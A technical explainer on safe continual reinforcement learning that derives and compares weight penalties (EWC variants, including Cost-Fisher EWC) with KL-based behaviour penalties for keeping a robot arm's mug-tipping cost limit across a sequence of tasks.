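# Keeping safety constraints across a sequence of tasks: penalties on weights compared with penalties on behaviour

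## The problem: a cost limit learned on one task and trained away on the next

Safe continual reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn several tasks in turn and must respect safety limits on all of them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its rewards. Where safety matters, engineers add a second number, the cost, and limit how much of it the agent may accumulate. Training on a new task changes the same neural network that learned to respect the limit on the old task, and the agent can lose that restraint. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting because networks that learn one task after another tend to lose what they learned earlier quickly and drastically.

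Some remedies penalise changes to the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that mattered for the old task, and others penalise changes in what the agent does. Comparing them requires defining "keeping a constraint", which is harder than it seems.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, simulated a good example of this problem. A robot arm has to close a faucet, with a coffee mug standing between them. The mug's position is random in each episode (one attempt of 500 time steps), and the agent observes it. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so it is 0 for an upright mug and 90 for one on its side. After two million training steps, the task changes to pushing a button, then to closing a drawer, and then the sequence of three tasks repeats once. The mug stays on the table throughout,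 and the same rule applies to it.

### Reward, cost and the limit

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward function R, a cost function C and a limit d. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. In the notation of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, slightly simplified, the expected total cost of a policy is

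J_C(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later steps. J(π) is the same sum with reward in place of cost. A policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d, and the learning problem is to find the feasible policy with the largest J(π). Where there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit. Some versions drop the discount and add up the cost over a fixed number of steps, as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, and that suits an arm with 500-step episodes.

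The E in the formula means that the limit applies to the average cost over episodes, so a single episode can exceed it. Suppose the arm knocks the mug over at step 100 and leaves it there. The remaining 400 steps at 90 degrees add up to a cost of 36,000. With an invented limit of 900 per episode, a policy that does this once in forty episodes and otherwise never touches the mug still satisfies the constraint, since 36,000 / 40 = 900. Coursey and colleagues work with soft constraints of this kind and leave hard ones, which the agent may never break, as an open problem.

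The network that holds the policy is the actor. Many methods also train critics, which are networks that estimate future outcomes under the current policy. A reward critic estimates future reward, and a cost critic estimates future cost, either from a state, V_C(s), or from a state and a first action, Q_C(s,a). Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, train the two side by side and call the cost critic a safety critic. The immediate cost is not enough because, as *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) points out, a state can be safe now and still lead to a violation. For example, a gripper swinging fast towards an upright mug has an immediate cost of zero but a high V_C.

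It is also a hazardous state, meaning that the expected future cost, Q_C, depends strongly on which action the arm takes. If the arm swings on, the mug falls, and if it brakes, the mug stays upright. V_C is also high when the mug already lies on its side, but that state is not hazardous unless the arm has learned to set the mug upright again, which the simulation allows in theory. Otherwise, every available action leads to about the same cost.

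### The goal across a sequence of tasks

Number the tasks, with the faucet as task 1 and the button as task 2. Coursey and colleagues assume that the changes are abrupt and that the agent knows when they happen. While the agent trains on task t, the goal is to

maximise J^(t)(π), subject to J_C^(k)(π) ≤ d^(k) for every task k from 1 to t.

For the arm, this means pushing the button as well as it can with a policy that would keep the mug within its limit on both this task and the earlier faucet task. Coursey and colleagues' full definition also requires reward on each earlier task to stay within a tolerance ε of what the best policy for that task achieved. It lets the cost function and the limit differ from task to task, whereas *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) had held the constraint fixed.

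The 2026 definition oddly imposes the limit from every state instead of on average over starting states. Taken literally, that includes states in which the mug already lies flat, where there may be no policy that can meet the limit. Reading the limit as an average over starting states, as Achiam and colleagues do, is more workable.

One set of weights may not be able to satisfy all of these conditions at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, describe the region of weights that works for every task as narrow and irregular, and increasingly so as tasks accumulate. Ordinary training on the button task doesn't search for that region, because it uses only button episodes. If the training signal leaves out cost, it doesn't penalise a path straight through the mug. If the signal includes cost, the optimiser still balances cost against reward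 only on button episodes, so it can't detect a mistake that would appear only at the faucet. Violations can also spike just after the task changes. This happened when Coursey and colleagues switched an arm from the faucet task to the button task under constrained policy optimization, the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same.

### Ways to lose a constraint, and ways to measure the loss

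Retention is the old task's cost after later training. To measure it for the arm, one would train on the faucet, train on the button, freeze the network, then run it on the faucet again and add up the tilt. The policies after the faucet and button training are π_1 and π_2. The final policy still meets the faucet constraint if J_C^(1)(π_2) ≤ d^(1), and the change in cost due to the later training is J_C^(1)(π_2) − J_C^(1)(π_1). This is the cost version of backward transfer, a standard measure that Wang and colleagues define as the average change in accuracy on old tasks from the end of each task's own training to the time of measurement. A positive value is bad here because it means the cost has risen.

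Cost right after a switch is separate from retention, and Yang and colleagues propose two measures for it. The "safety jump-start" is how much closer to the limit an agent with prior knowledge is in its first episodes on the new task than an agent that learns from scratch. The difference in "time to safety" is how many fewer interactions the agent with prior knowledge needs to become safe. Perfect retention doesn't guarantee a good result on either measure. For example, an arm that remembers exactly how to reach the faucet may hit the mug on its first reach for the button, because that reach passes through positions it never practised.

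The agent can also lose reward on the old task, which is what most of the continual-learning literature means by forgetting. Coursey and colleagues measure this loss as the average reward over 20 episodes at the end of one visit to a task minus the average over 20 episodes at the start of the next visit. On the mug task they use the success rate instead of reward.

In an invented example, the cost limit is 900 per episode. After faucet training, the arm closes the faucet in 90% of attempts at a cost of 400. It then trains on the button task, where the cost is 5,000 in the first twenty episodes and falls to 300 by the end. When the network is frozen and tested on the faucet again, the arm still succeeds 90% of the time, but the cost is 6,000 because it has learned a straighter reach that clips the mug. Reward forgetting is zero and the button task ended well within the limit, but the arm no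 longer meets the limit on the faucet task.

On a return visit, retention and switch cost are nearly the same, since the first episodes back at the faucet come before much retraining has happened. They differ on a first visit, when the agent has nothing to retain for that task. Published figures often mix the two. Coursey and colleagues report a "total cost", which is all the cost an agent incurs while training on a task, divided by the number of visits. It combines the cost of early unskilled behaviour, the jump at each switch and the long stretch of competent behaviour. This is a fair measure of how safe the learning process was, which an operator would care about, but a reader can't recover retention from it.

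### Why a low cost can mean nothing

A robot arm that never moves will never tip over a mug, so a low average cost is weak evidence until we know whether the agent can do its job.

In these experiments, a policy can have a low cost because it is bad at the task. Coursey and colleagues use running robots with a speed limit as well as the mug task, and they observe that a poor running policy usually doesn't violate safety, since breaking the limit takes some skill. In their 2025 study, two of the agents on a four-legged robot had low costs early on because they couldn't yet move fast enough to break the limit. On the mug task, the method with the lowest total cost succeeded in about 1% of attempts.

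Averages over tasks also hide forgetting. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) gives the example of a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, and a rigid one that scores the reverse. Both average 50%, although the first model forgot the first task and the rigid one learned nothing new.

So cost needs to be reported alongside the reward or success an agent reaches on the new task, and how fast it gets there, compared with training without any penalty. Wang and colleagues define a similar measure, intransience, as the new-task score of a reference model trained jointly on all the tasks minus that of the continual learner. Reference runs take a lot of compute, and *CORA* (2021), a benchmark for continual reinforcement learning, avoids them by comparing the agent's performance on a task before training on it with that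 of a random agent. This comparison can show whether earlier tasks helped, but not whether a penalty then held the agent back, which is the question here. *Continual World* (2021), the robotic benchmark from which the mug task descends, reports that many methods seem to sacrifice transfer to new tasks in order to forget less.

### The two penalties

Both families add a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Write L_new(θ) for the ordinary loss on the new task, with θ for all the weights together. A weight penalty gives

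L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i^old)²

Here θ_i^old is the value of weight i at the end of the old task, F_i is an estimate of how much that weight mattered, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the version of this method in which F_i is the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's output.

A behaviour penalty gives

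L(θ) = L_new(θ) + β · mean over s in A of KL( π_old(·|s) ‖ π_θ(·|s) )

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in nats, and is zero only when they are equal. The anchor policy, π_old, is a stored copy of the earlier policy that met the constraint. A is the set of anchor states on which the policies are compared, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For the arm, A might contain every state from some faucet episodes, or only the states where the gripper is beside the mug.

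van de Ven and colleagues call the two approaches parameter regularization and functional regularization. They suggest that the functional kind might be more effective, because the relation between a deep network's weights and its behaviour is so complex that estimates of a weight's importance are very hard to get right. The price is storage and a choice. EWC keeps old weights and importances and can throw the old states away, while a behaviour penalty needs suitable states to compare on, and van de Ven and colleagues regard the best way to pick them as largely an open question.

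The cost C appears in neither formula, so the penalties can protect the mug only indirectly, by limiting changes to weights that were important to behaviour near it or to action probabilities in states where it was at risk.

The obvious network to anchor is the actor, since it picks the actions, and both studies by Coursey and colleagues apply EWC only to the actor. Another candidate is the cost critic. In the mug case, it looks like a better thing to preserve than the reward critic, because a tipped mug is equally bad in every task, while the reward for a closed faucet is of no use in the button task. But a critic doesn't choose actions, so preserving it helps only if the actor's training uses its estimates, and the main method in the 2026 study uses the cost critic only for monitoring. A cost critic also estimates the cost of following one particular policy, so its old estimates become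 outdated as the actor changes. *Continual World* lists the regularization of ordinary critics, with no cost limit involved, among the most pressing unresolved issues.

In some designs, the actor and critics share their early layers, called a trunk, and each has its own output head. A weight penalty on the trunk then constrains all of them but leaves the heads free to change. The behavioural counterpart compares the trunk's activations on the anchor states, which van de Ven and colleagues call feature distillation. With either penalty, a change in the actor's head can still change the action, even if the trunk stays fixed.

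### Preserving a limit and enforcing one

Either kind of penalty can only preserve what the anchor policy already does. If that policy tips the mug in one faucet episode out of ten, a perfect penalty keeps the rate at one in ten. Neither kind contains information about dangers that first appear in the button task.

The agent has to learn about hazards in the current task from that task's own cost signal, which is separate from any penalty on weights or behaviour. The simplest method subtracts weighted cost from reward, so the agent trains on r − κC. Safe EWC, from Coursey and colleagues, does this with κ = 5 and combines it with EWC. Other methods use a Lagrange multiplier ν, a weight on cost that rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. Since the mug is on the table in every task, a cost signal during the button task may preserve much of the earlier caution without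 any penalty on weights or behaviour. If someone uses both the cost signal and a penalty and the cost falls, they can't tell which one caused it.

Separating the effects of the EWC penalty and the cost-shaped reward requires four training runs: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. The ablation experiment in the 2026 study starts with plain training, adds EWC, and then adds the cost-shaped reward, so it lacks a run with the cost-shaped reward alone. The closest substitutes in the study are safe-learning algorithms that handle cost by a different mechanism.

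## Derivation: what a weight penalty protects, on the policy and on the cost critic

EWC comes from a Bayesian argument about supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce known correct answers. A policy has no correct answers to reproduce, so only part of the argument applies. For a policy, EWC penalises changes to the actions the old policy took in the states it visited. This helps keep the policy within a cost limit, but it helps little in states that are dangerous and rare.

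### From Bayes' rule to a spring on each weight

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, treat training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Call the old task's data D_1 and the new task's data D_2. Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_1, D_2) = log p(D_2 | θ) + log p(θ | D_1) − log p(D_2 | D_1)

The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new task, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. All the information from the old task is therefore in the middle term, the posterior (the probability of each setting of the weights given D_1). A learner that could store the posterior exactly could discard the old data without losing information.

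No one can store it exactly for a neural network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, spells out this step. Old training ended at weights θ*, a minimum of −log p(θ | D_1). The slope there is zero, so near θ* the function is roughly a bowl:

−log p(θ | D_1) ≈ ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*) + constant

H contains the curvatures of the bowl. If the network predicts the old data almost perfectly and we ignore the prior, H is about N_1 · F, where N_1 is the number of old data points and F is the Fisher information matrix.

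That matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. The robot policy in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has only two hidden layers of 64 units, yet it has about 4,700 weights and 22 million pairs. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one value F_i per weight, so it ignores how changes to two weights might cancel or reinforce each other. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also replace N_1 with an adjustable strength λ. The result is the weight penalty from the previous section, (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)², added to the loss on the new task. It pulls weight i back towards its old value with a force of λF_i(θ_i − θ*_i), like a spring with stiffness λF_i.

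Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether EWC penalizes changes to the right weights most strongly. They trained a network on a single Atari game, added random noise to its weights and recorded the score. Noise mostly on weights with low Fisher values did less damage than noise spread evenly, as expected. But noise only in directions where the Fisher matrix predicts no effect did as much damage as the noise on low-Fisher weights, so EWC evidently leaves some important weights free to change.

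### The penalty on a policy

In supervised learning the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answers, and the derivation above goes through. Coursey and colleagues train their actors with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has a different kind of loss, based on how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. The old weights don't maximise the probability of any fixed set of correct actions, so the posterior has no clear meaning. The Fisher information still does, because a policy is a probability distribution over actions:

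F_i = mean over visited states s, and over actions a drawn from π_old(·|s), of (∂ log π_θ(a|s) / ∂θ_i)²

with the derivative taken at θ = θ*. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives an interpretation that suits this case: the diagonal measures how much the network's output would change after a small change in each weight. (It is also the local curvature of the KL divergence.) On an actor, then, the weight penalty protects the old action probabilities, and each state counts in proportion to how often the old policy visited it.

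After the arm's faucet training, we run the finished policy and record its states and actions. For each recorded pair, we compute the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to every weight and square it. We average the squares for each weight to get F_i. We then store F_i and θ*_i, which is two numbers per weight in addition to the network itself, and delete the recordings. During button training, we add the penalty to the actor's loss at every update.

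Published settings differ a lot. Coursey and colleagues use the final episode on the old task as the recording, while *Continual World* uses 2,560 samples from the agent's stored experience. λ is 400 for Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agents, 10,000 in *Continual World* (equivalent to 20,000 here, because its formula omits the ½) and 1 for Josifovski and colleagues. These values can't be interpreted without the scale of the Fisher values they multiply.

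### More than two tasks

When the arm starts learning the drawer task, training has to preserve two earlier tasks, the faucet and then the button. Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a separate penalty for each, centred on the weights at the end of that task. Huszár objects that this counts the faucet task twice, because the weights at the end of the button task were already a compromise between that task and the faucet penalty.

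An invented example with one weight shows the effect. The faucet loss is ½θ², which is lowest at 0, and the button loss is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Training on the button with the faucet penalty (λ = 1) ends at 0.5, which also minimises the sum of the two losses. But during drawer training, two separate penalties, centred on 0 and 0.5, pull the weight towards 0.25, which is closer to the faucet's minimum than to the button's.

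Huszár's derivation instead gives a single running penalty, which researchers call online EWC. It adds up the importances of all earlier tasks and centres the penalty on the latest weights, here 0.5, which is the right answer in this example. Online EWC stores two numbers per weight however many tasks there are, whereas separate penalties add two per weight for every task. *Continual World* uses the running penalty, while Safe EWC, the method of Coursey and colleagues, keeps a separate penalty for each task.

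For a safety constraint, the double counting may not be a bad thing. The running penalty is centred on the weights from the end of the last task. If λ was too small during button training and the arm became less cautious at the faucet, the new centre reflects that change, and the penalty then holds the weights near those less safe values. A separate faucet penalty keeps pulling the weights towards the values that met the limit. Huszár also derives a version with separate penalties whose centres correct for the double counting (in the example they would be 0 and 1). This version looks reasonable when one early task matters more than the others, though Huszár ran no experiments with it.

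### Estimating the Fisher information

The formula for F_i contains two averages, one over states and one over actions, and researchers compute them in different ways, often without saying which. Van de Ven compared five of these methods on image classification, where the "action" is the label the network gives to an image. The harder of his two benchmarks, Split CIFAR-10, divides ten kinds of image into five tasks.

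| Estimator | What it squares | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The gradient for every possible label, weighted by the label's probability | 84.9% |
| Exact, 500 images | The same, on a random subset | 84.6% |
| Sampled | The gradient for one label drawn from the network's own probabilities | 83.8% |
| Empirical | The gradient for the correct label | 83.3% |
| Batched empirical | The combined gradient of 128 images | 83.4% |
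| No penalty | – | 69.5% |

van de Ven recommends the exact version, on fewer samples if computing power is short. The evidence for this is moderate. The exact version beats the empirical one by 1.6 points over 30 runs, with standard errors of 0.65 and 0.77, so the gap is less than two standard errors if the runs are independent. On the easier benchmark, Split MNIST, the best results of all five were nearly the same.

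The difference in scale is much clearer. On Split MNIST, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. This is expected if the code averages gradients before squaring them, since positive and negative gradients cancel. For independent gradients with a mean of zero, a batch of 128 shrinks every F_i by a factor of about 128. A larger λ can undo this, but someone who copies λ from a project with a different estimator may get almost no protection without noticing, which would be a serious failure in a safety application.

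In reinforcement learning these labels need some care, because there is no correct action to plug in, only the action the policy produced. Josifovski and colleagues call their estimator empirical, and the formula in Coursey and colleagues looks the same. If the action is a random draw from the policy, however, this is the sampled version, which is right on average. The policy's most likely action can't replace the random draw. Policies for continuous actions usually output the mean and spread of a Gaussian, and the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is zero when the action equals the mean. *Continual World* avoids the issue by computing the average over actions analytically.

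The number of samples can also be misleading. Van de Ven found that 500 random images worked nearly as well as the full training set. An arm episode also has 500 steps, but they all come from one reach past one mug position, and each is nearly identical to the one before.

### Rare hazards in the average

This matters because F_i is an average over visited states. If the gripper is dangerously close to the mug in 1% of the samples, those samples make up 1% of the terms in the average.

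In an invented example, one weight affects the arm's actions only near the mug, where its squared gradient is 4, and another affects them everywhere, with a squared gradient of 0.5. If 1% of states are near the mug, their importances are 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 and 0.5. The penalty on the weight that keeps the arm off the mug is therefore about twelve times weaker, although near the mug that weight's squared gradient is eight times as large. Raising λ doesn't fix this, because it strengthens both penalties and makes the button harder to learn.

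A small recording makes this worse. Hazardous states come in runs, so 1% of samples might mean that one episode in twenty spends a fifth of its time near the mug. A recording of a single episode then has a 95% chance of containing no hazardous states. In that case, a weight that matters only in those states gets an importance of zero. *Continual World* sets a minimum of 0.00001 for every F_i, so changing such a weight still incurs a penalty, but a small one.

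The importance estimate can shrink further when the network is confident. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that the empirical Fisher scales each sample by the size of its loss gradient, so examples the network already gets right with high confidence hardly count, even though later training can still make it get them wrong. The same happens with a policy that chooses between discrete actions. Suppose the arm can only brake or swing, and it brakes with probability p. The Fisher information with respect to the network's raw output is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. A state where the policy has firmly learned to brake therefore counts about 25 times less than one where it is undecided.

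Sampling also makes this estimate unreliable. The squared gradient is 0.0001 each time the policy brakes and 0.98 for the rare swing. With five visits to the state, there is a 95% chance of sampling no swing, which makes the estimate about a hundred times too low. Averaging exactly over actions avoids this error but still gives 0.0099.

Gaussian policies don't have this weakness. Their importance with respect to the mean action is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the spread of the actions, so the penalty protects a policy more near the mug if its actions vary less there.

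Wiest corrects the empirical Fisher by dividing out the size of each sample's loss gradient, which raised accuracy by 2.0 points over ordinary EWC on ImageNet-R, an image benchmark. The experiments cover images, language, forecasting and diffusion models, but not reinforcement learning. The correction also does not reduce the 1% problem, because a rare sample still counts as only one sample.

Gracla, Bockelmann and Dekorsy (2023), in *A Multi-Task Approach to Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation*, avoid the dilution by changing the order of training. Their agent divides radio bandwidth among users. Occasionally a message becomes urgent and times out unless the agent sends it in the same time step. They first train the actor on urgent messages alone until it handles them well, then compute the Fisher information, and then train the actor for overall performance under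 the EWC penalty. Every sample in the Fisher average therefore involves an urgent message. They report results competitive with the usual remedy of adding extra urgent messages to the training data.

For the arm, this would mean practising with the mug in the way before anything else. It seems the most practical fix for dilution, but it only works for hazards that someone can identify in advance and stage on demand.

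### Weighting the Fisher information by cost

Coursey and colleagues bring cost into the formula directly. Their Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) computes

F_i = mean over samples n of [ 1/(c_n + 1) ] · (∂ log π(a_n|s_n) / ∂θ_i)²

where c_n is the cost at that step. A step without cost counts fully. In their running tasks, where speeding costs 1, a speeding step counts half. A step with the mug flat on the table, at a cost of 90, counts 1/91.

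Their reason is that ordinary EWC preserves bad behaviour as strongly as good. If the old policy sometimes violated the limit, the agent should be free to change the weights that produced the violations, but should keep those that produced high reward at low cost. They also wanted to leave the reward unchanged, because subtracting cost from it can interfere with learning on tasks with carefully designed rewards. CF-EWC therefore drops Safe EWC's cost-shaped reward.

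The weighting gives recovery from a violation less protection than anything else the policy does, but costly samples may be where caution matters most. A robot that is just over the speed limit and slowing down incurs a cost while doing the right thing. So does an arm that has nudged the mug to 20 degrees and is backing away, and that sample gets a weight of 1/21.

The weighting also has a timing problem, because c_n is the cost at that step and the decision that tips the mug comes earlier. In the episode from the previous section, the arm knocks the mug over at step 100 and leaves it there for 400 steps. If all squared gradients are equal, the first 100 steps make up 20% of the ordinary average and 96% of the cost-weighted one. They include the swing that knocks the mug over, which still has a cost of zero and so gets full protection. CF-EWC mostly frees the arm's behaviour after the mug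 has fallen. It also cuts the total importance to about a fifth, which acts like a smaller λ.

Freeing a weight doesn't make the policy safer either. With no cost in the reward, only the reward for pushing the button moves the freed weights. If the old policy never incurred any cost, every c_n is zero and CF-EWC is identical to EWC, so it can't give extra protection to the caution of a policy that was already safe. It is perhaps unsurprising that CF-EWC's total cost was close to that of plain EWC on all three of the paper's benchmarks.

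Weighting samples by hazard instead of cost would make more sense. Each sample's weight could be how much Q_C differs between the available actions, which is large just before a collision and small once the mug is down. This would require a cost critic with good estimates for actions that a safe policy rarely takes.

### The penalty on a cost critic

No published study appears to apply EWC to a cost critic, so the argument here rests on derivation. Coursey and colleagues penalise only the actor. Josifovski and colleagues pretrain a safe policy in simulation and then adapt it on a real robot arm. They state that they leave the reward and cost critics unpenalised so that both can adjust to the real robot. They mention related work by Ganie and colleagues on formations of mobile robots, but describe its safety as coming from barrier functions, which are not learned.

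A critic outputs a number, so it needs a probability distribution before it can have a Fisher information. Training it by squared error amounts to treating V_C(s) as the mean of a Gaussian with some noise variance σ². The log-probability of a future cost y is then −(y − V_C(s))²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its derivative is

∂ log p(y|s) / ∂θ_i = [ (y − V_C(s)) / σ² ] · ∂V_C(s)/∂θ_i

Squaring this and averaging over y replaces (y − V_C)² with σ², which leaves

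F_i = (1/σ²) · mean over s of (∂V_C(s)/∂θ_i)²

A weight in the cost critic is important if moving it would change the estimated cost in the recorded states. The penalty on the critic therefore approximately limits the squared change in those estimates.

Measuring tilt in radians instead of degrees would shrink every squared gradient by a factor of about 3,300, so σ² has to be on the same scale as the costs, or the same λ will give a different penalty strength for each cost function. The average over y also shouldn't be replaced with the observed costs, because each sample would then count in proportion to its squared prediction error, the problem Wiest describes, and the penalty would protect the critic most where its predictions had been wrong.

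The critic's estimates can affect behaviour through the actor's updates, through the multiplier ν if the algorithm uses the critic to judge whether the agent is over its limit, or through a filter that blocks actions with a high Q_C. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agents, by contrast, used a single network to estimate the value of each action and took the action with the highest estimate, so protecting the estimates also protected the behaviour.

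Freezing the cost critic completely while leaving the actor free would not change any action in Safe EWC, which uses the critic only for monitoring. In a method with a Lagrange multiplier ν, the multiplier falls towards zero while the button episodes stay under the limit, and at zero the critic no longer affects the actor's update. The algorithm of Josifovski and colleagues similarly follows only the reward gradient when cost is below the limit by a set margin.

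Even with a large ν, the updates during button training use button states. The critic may still correctly predict a high cost for swinging at the mug beside the faucet, but that estimate isn't used until the arm returns to the faucet, and by then the actor has changed. Protecting the critic but not the actor therefore doesn't prevent violations. Using the critic's faucet estimates during button training would require storing faucet states and training the actor on them too, which gives up the main advantage of EWC.

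A filter avoids this because it uses the critic to check each action before the arm takes it, whichever task the arm is on. It needs Q_C, since V_C doesn't depend on the action. But the importances for Q_C are computed from the old policy's actions, and a safe policy almost never swings at the mug. The cost of swinging is the estimate the filter most depends on, yet it has the fewest samples and so the weight penalty protects it least.

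The critic also becomes outdated. Suppose that beside the mug the old policy braked with probability 0.99 and swung with probability 0.01, and that a swing leads to a total cost of 36,000 and braking to none. The correct V_C is then 360. After button training, the actor swings half the time, so the correct value is 18,000. A critic that the penalty holds at its old weights still estimates 360, which is under a limit of 900 but too low by a factor of 50.

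A change in policy makes some values of Q_C wrong but not others. The cost of swinging is still 36,000, because the first action is given and the mug falls whatever the policy does next. But one step earlier, the cost of moving closer depends on what the arm will do when it gets there. The old critic's estimate is 360, which is correct only if the arm brakes. If the new policy is instead more careful than the old one, a protected critic overestimates cost and makes the agent needlessly cautious.

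The old estimates stay correct in one arrangement, where the system keeps a copy of the old policy and switches to it when the filter rejects an action, provided the environment hasn't changed. Q_C for the old policy is the expected cost of taking one action and then returning control to that policy, which is the quantity to check in this arrangement. But it would be simpler to freeze a copy of the critic as well, and then no penalty is necessary.

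*Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the closest experiment, which used a reward critic. Over a sequence of ten robot tasks, it kept the best EWC penalty on the actor and added one of varying strength on the critic. Average performance was 0.66 without the critic penalty and between 0.62 and 0.64 with it. A cost critic might do better, since the cost, unlike the reward, carries over between tasks. But the problem of an outdated policy applies equally to both critics, which is a good reason to expect little from penalising the critic's weights.

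### A trunk shared by actor and critic

The case for protecting a critic is stronger when the critic shares a trunk with the actor. The trunk turns raw observations into features, such as the distance from the gripper to the mug. Each weight in the trunk then has one importance for the actor and another for the critic, and the natural penalty uses the sum of the two.

Including the cost critic's importances in the penalty could preserve a feature that an actor penalty alone would miss. If the old policy stayed well clear of the mug, its actions may have depended very little on the exact distance, and the actor's Fisher values for that feature would be low. The cost critic would have needed the distance to make its estimates, so including its importances would keep the feature available to an actor learning to push the button. With costs in the tens of thousands, though, the critic's squared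 gradients will dominate the actor's unless σ² scales them down.

A penalty on the trunk leaves the heads free to change, but this matters less if each task has its own head, as in *Continual World*. Training on the button task doesn't change the faucet head, so the actions on the faucet task can change only if the trunk does, and a strong enough penalty on the trunk will preserve them.

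## Derivation: what a behaviour penalty protects, and what that implies for cost

A behaviour penalty compares the new policy's action probabilities with the anchor policy's, so no one has to work out which weights matter. This comparison also makes it easier to derive what the penalty implies for cost, but the resulting guarantees are weak over long episodes and depend heavily on the states chosen for comparison.

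### How the penalty works

A behaviour penalty adds to the new-task loss β times the average KL divergence between the anchor policy and the current policy over the anchor states. In the version that *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* tested, the program picks 10,000 random states from the agent's stored experience at the end of each task, runs the trained actor on them, and saves each state with the resulting action probabilities. During later tasks, each update draws 128 of these saved states, measures how far the current probabilities have moved from the saved ones, and adds the average, multiplied by β = 100, to the loss. *Reset & Distill* (2024) calls the same kind of store an expert buffer.

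Storing old states and their action distributions takes little memory for a simple robot. In those tasks, an observation has 12 numbers and an action distribution has 8 (a mean and a spread for each of four dimensions), so storing 10,000 states for each task takes 200,000 numbers. Online EWC stores about 400,000 numbers for an actor with about 200,000 weights. The stored states exceed that by the third task and reach two million numbers after ten, which is still small. Camera images would take far more memory, and some operators may not be allowed to keep old data.

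An engineer can keep a frozen copy of the old network instead of saved probabilities, and run it on the anchor states to compute the penalty. The penalty is identical for a fixed set of states, but the copy can also provide the old policy's action probabilities in states collected later. If the engineer discovers a new way for the arm to knock over the mug, they can recreate it in the simulator and add those states to the anchor set, provided that the old policy handles them safely.

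EWC approximates this penalty, because the Fisher information is the local curvature of the KL divergence. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a weight penalty of the same form from a KL penalty averaged over all the states the old policy visits. The approximation holds only while the weights stay close to their old values.

### The direction of the KL divergence

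The KL divergence isn't symmetric. Suppose that beside the mug the old policy brakes with probability 0.982 and the new one with probability 0.5, and that the arm swings otherwise. Then

KL(old‖new) = 0.982 ln(0.982/0.5) + 0.018 ln(0.018/0.5) ≈ 0.60 nats

KL(new‖old) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.982) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.018) ≈ 1.32 nats

KL(old‖new) and KL(new‖old) both average the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, each weighting it by the probabilities of the policy named first. The new policy swings 28 times as often, which is the dangerous change, but KL(old‖new) gives that action a weight of only 0.018, its probability under the old policy. If the old policy had never swung, KL(old‖new) would be ln 2, or about 0.69, while KL(new‖old) would be infinite.

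KL(new‖old) therefore seems the better choice when the danger comes from actions the old policy avoided. It also gives a smaller penalty when a policy becomes more careful. The penalty for going from swinging 10% of the time to 0.1% is 0.10 nats, compared with 0.37 nats for the opposite change.

A penalty on KL(new‖old) does worse when safety depends on an action that the old policy rarely took. Suppose the gripper creeps past the mug, and the old policy nudges it away on 5% of steps. If the new policy never nudges, KL(new‖old) is only ln(1/0.95), about 0.05, but KL(old‖new) is infinite.

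The direction of the KL divergence makes no difference for Gaussian policies that differ only in their mean action, but it matters when the spread changes. If the standard deviation of the arm's movements beside the mug doubles and the mean stays the same, KL(old‖new) is 0.32 nats per action dimension and KL(new‖old) is 0.81.

Published methods differ on which direction of KL to use. *Disentangling Transfer* uses KL(new‖old). Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019) tried both directions in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, where the method ties a policy to several of its earlier versions, and found that KL(new‖old) was often more stable. Luo and colleagues use KL(old‖new) because their proof, described below, averages over states that the old policy visits.

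### Matching probabilities, actions or critic outputs

A smaller store would keep only one action per state, drawn from the old policy, and train the new policy to make that action likely. Averaged over many draws, the loss −log π_θ(a|s) equals KL(old‖new) plus a constant, so the target is the same but the training signal is noisier. In the braking example, 18 of every 1,000 stored labels would be swings. Storing the old policy's most likely action instead removes those labels and trains the arm to brake every time, which is safer than the policy it copies. This works only where the most likely action is the safe one.

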